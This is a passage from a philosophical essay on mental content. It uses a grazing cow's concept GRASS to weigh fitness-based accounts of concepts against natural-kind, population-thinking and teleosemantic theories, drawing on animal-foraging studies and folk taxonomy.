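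### What cattle and sheep do when they can choose

The argument assumes that the cow has one state that covers everything it eats. Agricultural studies of how grazing animals choose between grass and clover make this doubtful.

Rutter, Orr and colleagues (2004), in *Dietary Preference of Dairy Cows Grazing Ryegrass and White Clover*, put 24 dairy cows in pairs on plots with ryegrass on one side and white clover on the other. Six pairs had plots that were 25% clover by area, and the other six had 75%. Using two proportions is important because a cow that eats half clover on a half-clover plot might just be eating what is in front of it. Observers watched each pair for about two days and noted every two minutes in daylight what the cows were doing and which plant they were on. The researchers also measured how fast cows ate each plant to estimate how much of each they had eaten.

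On the plots with 25% clover, clover made up about 63% of what the cows ate. Cows eat clover faster than grass (about 41 grams of dry matter a minute, compared with 27.5), but splitting their time between the two sides at random would still have given them only about a third of their food from clover, so they were clearly seeking it out. On the plots with 75% clover, the figure was 84.5%, close to what random grazing would produce. Cows on both kinds of plot ate some grass, even though they could easily have eaten only clover for two days.

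In *Diet preference for grass and legumes in free-ranging domestic sheep and cattle*, Rutter (2006) compared 18 sets of results like this one. With two exceptions, both in sheep, the animals took about 60% to 80% of their diet from the legume. One set of heifers showed a preference in only one of the three months studied. The preference doesn't seem to depend on the particular species, since it was similarly strong in ewes choosing between annual ryegrass and sulla (another legume) and in heifers choosing between perennial ryegrass and bird's-foot trefoil.

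A mixed diet could mean that the animals can't tell the plants apart. Rutter thinks this is implausible for sheep, which can learn to tell turfs of grass and clover apart behind a mesh, by sight and smell alone. He thinks it is unlikely for cattle too, because their preferences are so similar to those of sheep, but says this needs more research. The experiment with dairy cows can't settle this, because the plants grew in separate blocks and a cow could have learned which end of the field to walk to. But even then, the cow would have had to notice some difference between the plants, such as their taste, how easy they were to eat or how it felt afterwards.

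The animals' choices also change with their circumstances. They eat more clover in the morning and more grass towards evening. Animals producing milk generally eat more clover than others, and sheep that have gone without food eat less of it than usual. Sheep also prefer whichever plant their recent diet has lacked, although this preference wears off within hours. Rutter rules out the idea that they are eating as fast as possible, since eating only clover would be quicker. He leaves open several other explanations, including that they are balancing nutrients or reducing the risk from predators.

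### How far an aversion spreads

Choosing between two plants doesn't show that an animal groups plants together. Ginane and Dumont (2011), in *Do sheep (Ovis aries) categorize plant species according to botanical family?*, tested for such grouping in 12 lambs. Once a week for four weeks, six lambs ate tall fescue, a grass, and the other six sainfoin, a legume. Each time, the researchers gave them lithium chloride, which makes sheep feel sick. Two days later, all the lambs could choose between cocksfoot, a different grass, and alfalfa, a different legume, neither of which had made them ill.

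As the weeks went on, lambs that had been sick after eating sainfoin showed less preference for alfalfa than lambs that had been sick after eating fescue. So the aversion to one plant seems to have spread to another of the same type. But according to Scientific American's *Are Sheep Better at Botany than the US Government?*, the groups differed mainly in how much cocksfoot they ate, and their consumption of alfalfa changed little. This may be because the lambs had preferred alfalfa from the start.

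Sheep also group plants more finely, by species. Ewes that had felt ill after eating tall ryegrass later avoided short ryegrass too, but their choices between tall and short fescue did not change. *Characterization of grazing behaviour microstructure using point-of-view cameras* describes such results as evidence of nested categories, with species at one level and broader groups above it. It suggests that these categories save animals effort when they have many plants to choose from.

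### GRASS, FORAGE or several skills

These results suggest that FORAGE can't be the only concept a grazing animal has for plants. An animal with only that concept would treat ryegrass and clover alike, and sheep don't. If cattle resemble sheep here, the cow may well have a concept closer to GRASS, which covers ryegrass and cocksfoot but not clover.

The lambs' aversions spread roughly along botanical lines, which is awkward for the original argument, because the cow was supposed to show that the categories useful to an animal differ from botanical ones. A defender of natural kinds can explain the lambs' behavior: related plants tend to have similar chemistry, so an animal that has been poisoned by one legume has some reason to be wary of the next. The lamb would then be doing much the same with legumes as Millikan's veterinary student does with dogs.

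But the experiment used only two grasses and two legumes, so the lambs may have been responding to botanical family or to anything that goes with it, such as narrow leaves or a particular smell. A better test would include a lookalike such as a sedge. If lambs that had been sick after eating fescue avoided sedge as much as they avoided cocksfoot, they would be going by appearance. Even this wouldn't settle what their concept refers to, since an animal may recognise grasses by a fallible rule of thumb, as people do with gold.

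More plausibly, the cow has several skills. It can tell grass from clover, adjust how much of each it eats during the day, and learn to avoid what made it ill. The last column of the table is too simple because clover may be just what a cow needs at dawn and less useful in the evening. A stomach full of clover can also kill the cow by causing bloat, in which foam traps gas in the stomach. In the experiment with dairy cows, the researchers had mixed an anti-bloat drug into the cows' other feed, so the cows did not stay healthy on clover through their own skills alone.

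The benefit therefore comes from the whole diet, and several skills contribute to it, so the cow's thriving doesn't prove that each skill is working properly. Suppose that a cow needs grass in the evening, eats some clover that it mistakes for grass, and comes to no harm. The skill that tells the two plants apart has still failed. If selection kept that skill because it distinguished grass from clover, then we can judge it by whether it distinguishes the plants, and not just by the cow's health.

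Defenders of the fitness-tracking account can accept this and say that the skill only has to respond to whatever makes grass and clover differ as food, perhaps protein or speed of digestion, and that a plant's family is irrelevant. But they can no longer say that GRASS is an adequate concept just because the cow eats well.

### Senses that serve the body

Research on human senses and concepts supports the idea behind the cow example. Kathleen Akins, in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996), attacked the assumption that the senses exist to report accurately what the world is like. Her main example is the skin's sense of temperature. The skin has separate receptors for warmth and cold, distributed unevenly over the body. They respond strongly when the temperature changes and then respond less. Their response also depends on how warm the skin already was, so the same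 bowl of water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other.

Akins thinks this design would be poor for a thermometer but makes sense given what the body needs. Heat that is harmless to one part of the skin may damage another, and a sudden change may require a quick response. The receptors react to temperature in ways that help protect the body. Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because they are organised around their owner's concerns. A cow's senses might work the same way, grouping plants by how they will affect the cow.

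In a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Kenneth Aizawa suggests another explanation of why such senses are useful. A primate's visual system may represent red, roundish things, which helps the primate because such things are often fruit. On his suggestion, the visual system represents something about the world quite accurately, and this is useful because colour is reliably connected with food.

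Akins's argument also concerns the senses, and she doesn't claim that it extends to everything built on them. People can think about lasting objects with properties of their own, and Akins considers this a further achievement that the senses alone can't explain. Her work makes premise 3 more plausible because it describes a system that evolved to serve the body without measuring anything accurately. The dispute is over whether concepts go beyond the senses in this respect.

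### Categories made for a purpose

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou comes closer to premise 1. He holds that a concept is a skill for producing whatever representation suits the situation, rather than a fixed summary of a category. Someone thinking about a chair on an aeroplane will consider how it reclines and where the belt is, while in a theatre the same person will consider the view. On this account, the skill is good because it prepares people to deal with the chair in front of them.

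In the 1980s, Barsalou also studied categories that people put together to reach a goal, such as things to save from a burning house. Children, pets and photographs have almost nothing else in common, but people agree fairly well about which things are good examples. He found that people judge examples of such categories to be good when they come close to an ideal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories, although most diet foods have some. In BIRD, by contrast, a good example is largely one that resembles other birds.

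FORAGE looks like one of Barsalou's categories, with an ideal plant that is nourishing, safe and quick to eat. Things to save from a fire, another of his categories, are not a natural kind on any ordinary view, and nobody thinks the concept is defective for that reason. So Barsalou's categories are clear cases of sound concepts that don't match a natural kind. But people usually build these categories out of concepts they already have. Someone deciding what to save from a fire needs to recognise the cat, and it doesn't follow that CAT should be judged by the same standard as THINGS TO SAVE FROM A FIRE.

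The psychologist Hampton sorts everyday concepts into three levels according to what validates them, and treats natural kinds as only one of several types. If he is right that the source of validation varies, an argument about FORAGE doesn't necessarily apply to GOLD.

### Concepts that help where they don't apply

*Experimental philosophy of science*, a forthcoming paper about scientists' concepts, supports Premise 2 in a different way. It criticizes the habit of studying a concept mainly by asking which things fall under it and why. Disinformation researchers, for example, have used models from the study of viruses. The concept VIRUS has helped them explain how false claims spread, even though disinformation is not a virus and they need not think it is. Researchers have likewise applied models of fluids to traffic jams. A list of everything that counts as a virus or a fluid would leave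 out these uses of the concepts.

The paper applies this to a survey by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who asked psychologists and neuroscientists whether various statements about a fictional brain-imaging experiment were correct. The participants were less sure whether a neuron's activity "represents" faces than whether the neuron "responds to" them. Favela and Machery concluded that scientists should reform or drop the concept of representation. *Experimental philosophy of science* objects that uncertainty about what counts as a representation doesn't show that the concept is useless, since it may help scientists in other ways, for example by directing their attention or suggesting questions.

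This is a good reason to think that concepts can be valuable for more than correct classification, but a much weaker reason to replace correctness with usefulness. Researchers who call disinformation a virus would still be wrong to expect it to have DNA, and their models help partly because they know which features of viruses to leave out. The example suggests that a concept can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so we need both to describe it.

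It also creates a difficulty for premise 1, which treats a concept as a way of sorting things. The philosopher Justin Fisher had already proposed studying when people regularly benefit from using a concept, which is close to what the fitness-tracking account recommends. The paper objects that Fisher still expects the benefit to come from classification. The same objection could be made to the cow argument, in which GRASS is useful only because it sorts plants.

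### Whether the cow has a concept at all

Theorists who reserve the word "concept" for deliberate thought will object that the cow only discriminates between plants, so its case can't show what concepts have to match. Other definitions allow the cow to have a concept. *Adaptive Development of Koncepts in Virtual Animats*, a paper about simulated animals, counts a system as having a "koncept" of an object if it can detect different instances of it, and uses the altered spelling to avoid arguments about the ordinary word. In *Two Kinds of Concept*, Gualtiero Piccinini distinguishes implicit concepts, which resemble prototypes and may include some causal information, from the explicit concepts that humans use in language. He counts skills for coping with one's surroundings as conceptual, and admits that his disagreement with philosophers who call them non-conceptual is partly about words. But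 a critic could fairly say that these views use the word so broadly that we can learn little from the cow about the concepts people argue over.

Colin Allen proposed a more demanding test in 1999. He thought it reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of Xs if it systematically tells some Xs from some non-Xs, can detect some of its own errors, and can learn to do better as a result. An example he had discussed earlier with Marc Hauser shows why the first condition isn't enough. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest because they respond to oleic acid, a chemical that builds up in corpses. If an experimenter puts the chemical on a living ant, the others carry it out too, even though it is struggling. The ants ordinarily tell dead nestmates from living ones well enough, but they don't correct their mistake when the ant they are carrying struggles.

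Sheep meet Allen's first condition, but it is less clear that they meet the other two. The lambs that avoided alfalfa had learned from being ill, but they had not discovered that they had misidentified anything. The sainfoin was still sainfoin, and the experimenters had changed the effects of eating it. To meet Allen's conditions, an animal would have to mistake another plant for grass, notice the error on closer inspection, and become better at telling the difference.

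The fitness-tracking account has a deeper problem with Allen's test, which relies on the idea that a mistake is taking a non-X for an X. An animal could make and correct such a mistake without any harm, whereas if a mistake were just a bad outcome, a lamb would detect its mistake by feeling sick. Anyone who uses the test to prove that the cow has a concept has therefore already accepted a standard other than usefulness.

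Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels proposed different criteria in 2007. An animal must represent different properties of the same object, and the same property in different objects, without being driven entirely by the immediate stimulus. It must also represent a property as one of a range, so that red belongs with green and not with triangular. Their best example is Alex, a grey parrot that Irene Pepperberg trained to answer questions in English. Alex could name the colour or the shape of a single object, depending on which she asked about.

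No sheep has done anything quite like this, but there are hints of the ability. Ewes consider the height of grass when they choose where to graze, but ignore it when they generalize an aversion from one plant to another. This suggests they can use two properties of one plant for different purposes. According to the review *Farm Animal Cognition*, dwarf goats can also learn to pick the odd one out of four symbols and apply the rule to new sets, which requires comparing the symbols and not just responding to a particular shape. There is less evidence for cattle, so it remains unclear whether the cow passes.

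Meeting the criteria of Newen and Bartels would also create a problem for the fitness-tracking account. The cow was a good example because its state led directly to eating or not eating, and the result could be good or bad for it. An animal that met the criteria could use the same concept to find a plant, avoid it, compare it with another or remember where it grew. Defenders could then no longer judge the concept by a single outcome, which is the problem Rupert raised for Godfrey-Smith. They could judge it by how much it helps across all its uses, but the more uses a concept has, the more strongly the argument from induction applies to it.

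## Populations instead of classes

Both sides of the dispute about the cow ask whether its concept GRASS fits the botanist's grass family or the plants that nourish cattle. Some critics reject the question. They argue that asking which class a concept picks out assumes that living things come in groups with defining properties, when in fact they come in populations whose members vary and whose make-up changes over time. If no property defines grass, there is no class of grasses for the cow's concept to match.

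### Mayr's contrast and Sober's analysis

The biologist Ernst Mayr drew the contrast behind this critique in the 1950s. In his terms, a typological thinker believes that each species has a type from which its members deviate, while a population thinker believes that the differences among members are real and the type is only an average. A typologist who measures the ryegrass in a field looks for the plant's proper height and blames poor soil for the exceptions. A population thinker cares about the spread of heights, because cattle may eat the tallest plants before they set seed and so make later generations shorter.

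Mayr presented this as a change that Darwin brought about, but Wilson, Barker and Brigandt (2007), in *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, report that historians have found the story mistaken about Linnaeus and other important figures. *A temporary oversimplification* also traces Mayr's contrast to two earlier ones, by George Gaylord Simpson and Theodosius Dobzhansky. The critique of classes doesn't depend on this history, and it is more affected by an ambiguity that Hey (2011) describes in *Regarding the Confusion Between the Population Concept and Mayr's "Population Thinking"*. Mayr's "population thinking" is a view about variation among individuals, but biologists also use "population" for an entity, such as the herring in one fjord. Living things could vary without forming bounded local groups, so an argument about variation doesn't automatically support a claim about local populations.

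Elliott Sober gave the best-known philosophical analysis of Mayr's contrast in 1980. He argued that variation alone doesn't refute essentialism. An essentialist can say that every organism has a natural state, which it would reach if nothing interfered, much as Aristotle thought that a heavy object falls unless something holds it up. Sober objected that modern genetics doesn't rely on any such state. A ryegrass plant grows tall in a hay meadow, and a genetically identical one stays low under constant grazing. A geneticist can predict the height in each setting, but nothing in the theory makes either height the plant's natural one.

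Wilson and his co-authors also think that variation is the decisive problem for essentialism about living things. A biologist who has studied one tiger can't ignore how it differs from others, the way a physicist can with an electron, because differences between tigers help to explain how tigers evolve. They consider this a better argument than more familiar ones, such as the argument that species have vague boundaries.

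### Species as individuals

Michael Ghiselin went further in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974). He argued that a species is an individual rather than a class, in the logical sense in which a business firm is an individual. The name of a species is then a proper name, and the species has no defining properties. A tiger is a part of its species rather than an instance of it, as an employee is part of a firm. David Hull defended the same view, arguing that a species must exist at a particular place and time to evolve. If tigers died out and animals exactly like them later evolved from other ancestors, those animals would belong to a new species. An atom with 79 protons, however, is gold wherever it came from.

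Wilson and colleagues object that the parts of a typical individual, such as a dog, touch one another and work together, whereas members of a species live apart and many never affect one another. The members may change in similar ways because they face similar conditions, but that doesn't make them parts of one individual.

The proposal disrupts theories of reference less than it might seem to. Millikan already gives concepts of kinds and concepts of individuals the same structure, so she could accept that a concept of ryegrass is like a concept of an individual such as Xavier. The concept would still have an extension of a sort, made up of the plants that are parts of ryegrass. A plant would be part of ryegrass because of its ancestry, regardless of what it had in common with the others.

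### The plants the cow has met

The critique applies to concepts in two ways. It may concern what a concept is about, or it may concern the concept itself.

A cow deals with the plants in a few fields. It has never been affected by bamboo on a Chinese mountain or by grass that will grow a century from now. An explanation of how the cow learned to graze would describe the plants in its fields and what happened when it ate them. If the cow inherited part of its skill, the explanation would also include the plants its ancestors ate, which grew in particular places too. The explanation doesn't refer to all grass everywhere, so the cow's concept may be about a local population only.

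This would shrink the extension of GRASS to the plants in the cow's fields. If a farmer sold the cow and it started to eat ryegrass in another county, it would be misapplying the concept, although the new ryegrass may be just like the old. A critic could reply that the cow's concept has no fixed extension, only a history of dealings with plants and a tendency to treat new plants in certain ways. But then we need to explain why the tendency still works in the new county. It works because the ryegrass there resembles the ryegrass in the old fields, mainly because they share ancestors. That is close to Millikan's explanation of why people can learn about real kinds.

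The argument also needs more support for its step from what explains a skill to what the skill is about. Most of the world's gold has never affected any particular goldsmith, yet nobody concludes that a goldsmith's concept GOLD refers only to the metal in his own workshop. Some property that his samples share explains his success, and other gold may have it too. To show that the cow's concept is purely local, the critics would have to show that the cow's success depends on something found only in its own fields.

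A concept that picks out a local population is sometimes more useful for making decisions than one that picks out a whole species. Only some tall fescue carries a toxic fungus, so a cow that learned to eat the plant in one district may be poisoned in another, and a cow that learned to avoid it may miss good food. A concept that covered all tall fescue and nothing else would not help either cow much.

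### Skills that vary from cow to cow

The cows in a herd don't have exactly the same skill either, because they inherit slightly different senses and learn from different meals. When ten cows look for grass in a field, all ten might accept ryegrass, seven might also accept sedge, and one might accept clover. A typologist would say there is one concept GRASS, which some of the cows have imperfectly. A population thinker could say that "the concept GRASS" names the whole collection of skills, which are connected because cows inherit some of their abilities and calves learn from older animals what to eat. The variation would then matter, because if sedge became scarce or poisonous, the cows that refuse it would do better.

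The nearest published support is Buckner's *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, which argues that learning changes concepts gradually, much as natural selection changes species. As people become experts, their concepts pass through intermediate forms between standard types, such as a prototype and an ideal model. A trainee vet might at first recognise lameness from a few typical cases and end up comparing each animal with an ideal gait, with no sudden switch between the two. Buckner concludes that philosophers of psychology should either stop asking whether prototypes are a natural kind or find an account of kinds that doesn't rely on similarity. He limits this conclusion to CONCEPT as a category in psychology and separates it from the question of whether a particular concept, such as CHIMPANZEE, picks out a kind. His argument therefore supports the claim that concepts vary and change, but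 not the claim that GRASS has no single extension.

If GRASS is a population of skills, one could replace its extension with the proportion of cows that treat each plant as grass, such as 100% for ryegrass, 70% for sedge and 10% for clover. These proportions describe the herd well and would show how it changed from year to year, but they don't determine which cows are right. A poisonous plant wouldn't become grass or food even if nine cows in ten ate it.

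A defender of kinds can account for the variation more simply by saying that the ten cows might have ten conceptions of one thing, like people who believe different things about arthritis. This reply works if something gives the cows' skills a common target. Human speakers share a language, in which they can defer to doctors about arthritis. Cows have no language, so their common target would have to come from a shared history of selection, and whether that history favoured attention to grass or to food is an open question. Because the cows differ, anyone who talks about "the extension of GRASS" needs to explain what makes it the same for every cow, though the differences don't prove that a common target is missing.

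### Kinds without essences

The usual reply is that the critique works against classes but not against natural kinds. Boyd's property cluster kinds have no defining property, so their members can vary and still form a kind. Wilson and his co-authors defend this view because it allows for variation and still explains why biologists can generalise.

They add that biologists need kinds whose members don't form a population. Ecologists generalise about predators, for instance. Spiders and wolves aren't parts of one individual or confined to one place, but they share relations to other animals that support explanations and predictions. Biologists also treat tRNA, a molecule that helps cells build proteins, as a kind, though the tRNA in one person's body and the tRNA in another's aren't parts of a larger thing. If ecologists can treat predators as a kind, forage might also qualify, though as a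 thinner kind than a species, since plants can share a relation to cattle even if they have little else in common.

Paul Griffiths offered a different reply in 1999. He accepts descent as the essence of a species or a larger branch of the tree of life. Descendants inherit their ancestors' features and resemble them until something changes those features, so knowing where an organism belongs in the tree supports inferences about its other features. For example, a botanist who identifies a plant as a grass can make good guesses about its flowers before seeing them.

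Boyd's and Griffiths's replies don't always agree. Ereshefsky and Reydon, in *The Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds*, describe how a new species often begins when a population becomes cut off from the rest. The separated organisms may keep the same features for a very long time. Classifying by similarity will put both groups in one species, while classifying by history may put them in two. Evolution also produces similarities without shared descent. So a defender who says that the cow's concept refers to a natural kind still has to choose between kinds based on similarity and kinds based on history. Similarity seems the better choice, because a cow can taste a plant but can't detect its ancestry.

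### Where one kind shades into another

Both replies require some difference between one kind and the next. Buckner challenges this with ring species, in which neighbouring populations interbreed around a loop, but the two that meet where the loop closes do not. His example is the gulls around the Arctic. Dorit Liebers and colleagues concluded from DNA evidence in 2004 that these gulls don't form such a ring, but biologists have described better cases, such as the greenish warblers around the Tibetan plateau. Buckner's point would hold even without ring species, since every species blends into its ancestors if one goes far enough back.

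Buckner distinguishes several ways in which two candidate kinds can be related, which pose increasingly serious problems:

- Members of each kind look alike, and similar causes explain why.
- The visible features of the two kinds shade into each other, but small changes in one underlying cause explain the whole range.
- Both the visible features and their causes shade into each other.
- Scientists get wider or narrower kinds depending on how abstractly they describe the causes.

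When features and causes both vary gradually, Buckner thinks any dividing line is arbitrary, even for somebody who knows all the facts. The line might still be useful, but drawing it would not be a discovery.

He also says that gradation comes in degrees, which limits what it shows about the cow. Ryegrass crosses with meadow fescue, and farmers sow the hybrids for their animals. Whether a particular hybrid counts as ryegrass may be partly a matter of convention. No living plants link grasses and clovers in this way, because their common ancestor lived long ago and the plants between them are extinct. So a cow that distinguishes grass from clover is responding to a real gap, though one that distinguishes ryegrass from fescue may not be.

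Clarke (2025), in *Kind concepts as idealised models*, goes further than Buckner. She argues that scientists construct concepts as they construct models, rather than finding kinds ready-made. They leave out and distort some of the facts to make the rest easier to use. A concept goes beyond the facts as a line on a graph goes beyond the points it joins. When Socrates died, he stopped talking, breathing and thinking at different times, and many of his cells lived on for hours. People chose one moment in this process to call his death. They could also have drawn the boundaries of a dog differently, for instance by starting its life with the separate egg and sperm. Clarke still thinks that some ways of dividing things up suit the facts and our purposes better than others.

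The comparison with models explains how a concept can be useful without being exactly true of anything. But models normally represent something. If a concept of dogs idealises real patterns among living things, it is good partly because it captures those patterns, and a defender of natural kinds can accept that its edges are conventional. Clarke is less persuasive when she says that no experiment can determine whether a substance is lithium, because people have to choose the boundary first. Once chemists have chosen atomic number, an experiment can settle the question, and few other boundaries would have served them nearly as well. It is also unclear how her account extends to cows, which get the boundaries of their concepts from selection and learning rather than by choosing them.

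### Kinds that serve many purposes

Even if people's purposes help to determine kinds, a category needs more than usefulness to be a natural kind. Franklin-Hall (2014) explains why in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*. If usefulness were enough, and people cared only about picking out three particular ceiling fans and a geranium, those four objects would make up a natural kind, which is absurd.

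She nevertheless rejects the realist view that kinds are wholly independent of us. Realists usually learn what the kinds are from the categories scientists use, and those categories depend partly on what scientists want to explain. The philosopher Robin Hendry suggests that if early chemists had cared more about the speed of reactions, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. Realists then have to explain why our interests happened to lead us to the kinds that exist independently of us. They can't simply point to the success of science, because inquirers with other interests could succeed equally well by their own standards.

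Franklin-Hall proposes that a natural kind is a grouping that serves many different inquirers, including possible ones whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from ours. She calls such groupings bottlenecks because inquirers with many different purposes converge on them. They exist because many features occur together in the same things. Ryegrass would probably qualify, since a farmer, a botanist and someone with hay fever all have reasons to tell it from other plants, and each can learn from what the others discover. The grouping "plants that suit a dairy cow at dawn" would probably not qualify, because it serves too few purposes.

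Ereshefsky and Reydon object that nobody can check which categories merely possible inquirers would use. They propose testing actual classifications instead. The categories must achieve the aims for which people introduced them, and they must do so because they depend on some aspect of the world and not just on human decisions. Mayr classified animals that interbreed as one species because he wanted to identify groups that evolve together. His scheme passes because interbreeding does help hold such groups together. Bacteriologists instead want stable groups that are easy to identify again, and they choose genetic markers that achieve this aim. A 1960s movement to classify organisms by overall similarity, without any theory, fails the test because organisms are similar in endless ways and biologists need a theory to decide which similarities to count. The category "Canadian permanent resident"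 fails because a government simply decided who would count as one.

This account is more compatible with the fitness-tracking view than any other theory of natural kinds considered here. FORAGE serves an aim because of real facts about plants and digestion. But if every useful category that depends on facts is a natural kind, then saying that a concept picks out a natural kind means little more than that it is useful for a reason.

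In *Philosophy without natural kinds*, Ludwig (2024) objects that Ereshefsky and Reydon's account is too broad for researchers who study how different cultures classify plants and animals. These researchers often use "natural kind" for groupings that unrelated cultures recognise, but the account also admits categories found in only one place. Ludwig also objects that the account can be too narrow for researchers who want to understand those local categories. Some communities, for example, classify whales as fish, which makes sense for people who hunt both in the sea. Ereshefsky and Reydon had said that such a category isn't a natural kind unless the community has a well-confirmed explanation of how it works. They later allowed that an outside researcher could supply the explanation. Ludwig replies that it would be odd if a community's categories of whales or cows became natural only when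 an academic explained them.

Ludwig concludes that no single definition of "natural kind" can serve all the purposes for which philosophers and scientists use the term. In *From naturalness to materiality* (2023), he recommends asking separate questions, such as how stable a cluster of properties is and how many purposes a category serves. He would drop the label "natural" and study how far the material world limits how people can usefully classify it. With this approach, one could describe how the cow's concept relates to plant families, nutrients and local conditions without deciding whether any of these is a natural kind.

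### What other cultures call a plant or an animal

Comparing unrelated cultures comes close to testing Franklin-Hall's proposal, because they are real groups of people with different aims. Mayr found that people in the mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. The anthropologist Brent Berlin and the botanists Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven later studied the plant names of Tzeltal Maya speakers in Mexico. In an early sample of 200 names, only about a third matched a single botanical species. In a fuller study of 471 basic plant categories, published in 1974, about three-fifths did, and most of the others covered several species, often closely related ones.

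Berlin argued that agreement of this kind is strongest at one rank, which he called the folk generic. It includes everyday categories such as oak and robin, and it usually corresponds to a scientific species or genus. He thought people everywhere recognise these groups because the gaps between them are obvious, and Atran reached a similar view. The match is much worse above this rank, where people commonly have broad categories such as tree, vine and grass, which depend on how a plant grows. The Tzeltal category that Berlin's group translated as "grass" covers narrow-leaved, grass-like plants but leaves out maize, which is botanically a grass. A cow whose concept GRASS included sedge would be grouping plants in a way that people do too.

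The agreement also mostly concerns organisms in one place. Mayr himself noted that species are most distinct where they live side by side and hardest to separate when biologists compare populations across a continent. A village naturalist sees few of the intermediate forms that trouble Buckner. A genus often has only one species in a small area, so it can be hard to tell whether a folk category matches the species or the genus. Even good local agreement therefore doesn't show that the villagers' categories and the scientific ones cover the same organisms everywhere.

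Later critics argued that Berlin paid too little attention to use. Eugene Hunn, who had also studied Tzeltal classification, pointed out that Tzeltal speakers distinguish many sorts of caterpillar, including some they eat and some that damage crops, but group most adult butterflies and moths together. Since each caterpillar belongs to the same species as the adult it becomes, people must be drawing these distinctions for practical reasons. In New Guinea, Ralph Bulmer found that Kalam speakers class bats with birds but exclude the cassowary, a large flightless bird. He attributed the cassowary's exclusion partly to its unusual build, but mainly to its special place in Kalam ideas about kinship and hunting.

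Shared human senses could also explain some of the agreement. Tzeltal farmers and European botanists have the same sort of eyes, so they may notice the same gaps. Creatures with other senses would make a better test, and some researchers look for similar agreement between artificial neural networks.

Douglas Medin, Atran and colleagues compared tree experts in the Chicago area in 1997. Taxonomists and park maintenance workers sorted trees largely by botanical likeness, though they gave different weight to different features. Landscapers sorted them by use, such as giving shade or lining a street. But when asked which trees were likely to share a disease, the landscapers didn't rely on these groups, and a tree's genus mattered more. They seem to have had both kinds of category and to have used the botanical kind to predict something new.

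## What makes a concept's use a mistake

Suppose a landscaper mistakes an ash for a maple and plants it, and it gives all the shade the owner wanted. Anyone who judges concepts only by their results will find it hard to say that she was wrong but lucky, because the result was good. Results can also be bad when nobody has misidentified anything. A toad may recognise a beetle as prey, eat it, and die of a parasite the beetle carried. A theory of concepts has to distinguish false applications from unlucky ones, and the outcome on a single occasion doesn't do this.

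Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks. Papineau thinks the belief still failed, because its job was not just to get the monkey a drink but to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and there was none. Similarly, an insect's camouflage fails at its job if it doesn't hide the insect from a bird, even if it happens to save the insect by delighting a child whose laughter scares the bird away.

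So someone who judges concepts by usefulness can appeal to a concept's selected function instead of the outcome of each use. But this helps only if the function determines which condition the concept has to match, and philosophers disagree about how it could.

### Why HORSE doesn't mean "horse or cow on a dark night"

Jerry Fodor raised the disjunction problem, which Rupert's theory was meant to solve. If HORSE refers to whatever reliably causes people to think it, then it also refers to cows on dark nights, and someone who thinks HORSE when seeing such a cow is correct. No other use of the concept would be a mistake either, since whatever caused it would be part of the concept's extension.

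Defining what a concept applies to by usefulness has the same problem. If MAPLE applies to whatever it is useful to treat as a maple, it applies to maples and also to ash trees outside the houses of people who want shade, so the landscaper made no mistake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that Fodor published a solution, asymmetric dependence, in 1987 and refined it in 1990. Cows that look like horses cause HORSE only because horses do, so if horses stopped causing it, those cows would too. But if people learned to recognise cows in the dark, and cows stopped causing HORSE, horses would still cause it. HORSE therefore refers to horses. Unlike Rupert's theory, Fodor's doesn't need a rule that only natural kinds can compete.

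The solution works less well for an animal that responds to a simple appearance. Beetles make a toad snap only because of how they look, and other things that look the same would still make it snap even if beetles didn't. The toad's brain state would then refer to the look, so a toad that snapped at a scrap of cardboard that looked like a beetle would not be making a mistake.

Teleosemantic theories allow for error in another way, by making a state's content depend on functions. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, so a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. On these theories, a state can therefore represent something that isn't there.

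### Four rules for fixing content

Most of these theories distinguish a producer, which makes a representation, from a consumer, which uses it to guide what happens next. In a toad, the producer is part of the visual system, and the consumer is the set of mechanisms that turn the animal and shoot out its tongue. Call the state that passes between them R. Four philosophers have proposed different conditions for R to represent some circumstance C:

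1. Karen Neander: selection kept the producer because it produced R in response to C.
2. Ruth Millikan: C had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way, meaning the way it worked on the past occasions that led selection or learning to keep it.
3. David Papineau: C ensures that the behaviour R prompts will achieve the consumer's purpose.
4. Nicholas Shea: the relation between R and C explains how the system succeeds at the tasks for which selection or learning stabilised it.

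Neander's rule develops Fred Dretske's idea that a representation represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a difficulty Dretske saw with this idea, involving certain ocean bacteria. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented where the mud is if their function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but they have represented the field correctly if their function is to indicate the local magnetic field.

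Dretske responded in 1986 by requiring learning. An animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of signs that its state could represent instead. But this rules out errors by innate senses, and he later seems to have dropped it as a general requirement. Neander proposes a different condition. A toad's visual system responds to light from a beetle as well as to the beetle, but selection kept the response to light because it was a means of responding to the object. The toad's visual state therefore represents the object, not the light.

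Millikan holds that what a signal represents depends on what its consumer needs in order to respond successfully. Beavers slap the water with their tails, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger at that place and time, even if most splashes are false alarms. Diving also required gravity, but interpreters of Millikan point out that gravity is present whether or not a beaver splashes, so it isn't part of what the splash represents.

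A harder objection is that a frog benefits from catching a fly only if the fly isn't infected and no crow is waiting nearby, so Millikan's rule seems to imply that the frog's brain state represents those conditions too. Millikan replies that the frog's eyes pick up no signs of infection or crows, so the visual system can't have the function of producing a state that matches those conditions. This reply makes her rule depend on the producer as well as the consumer.

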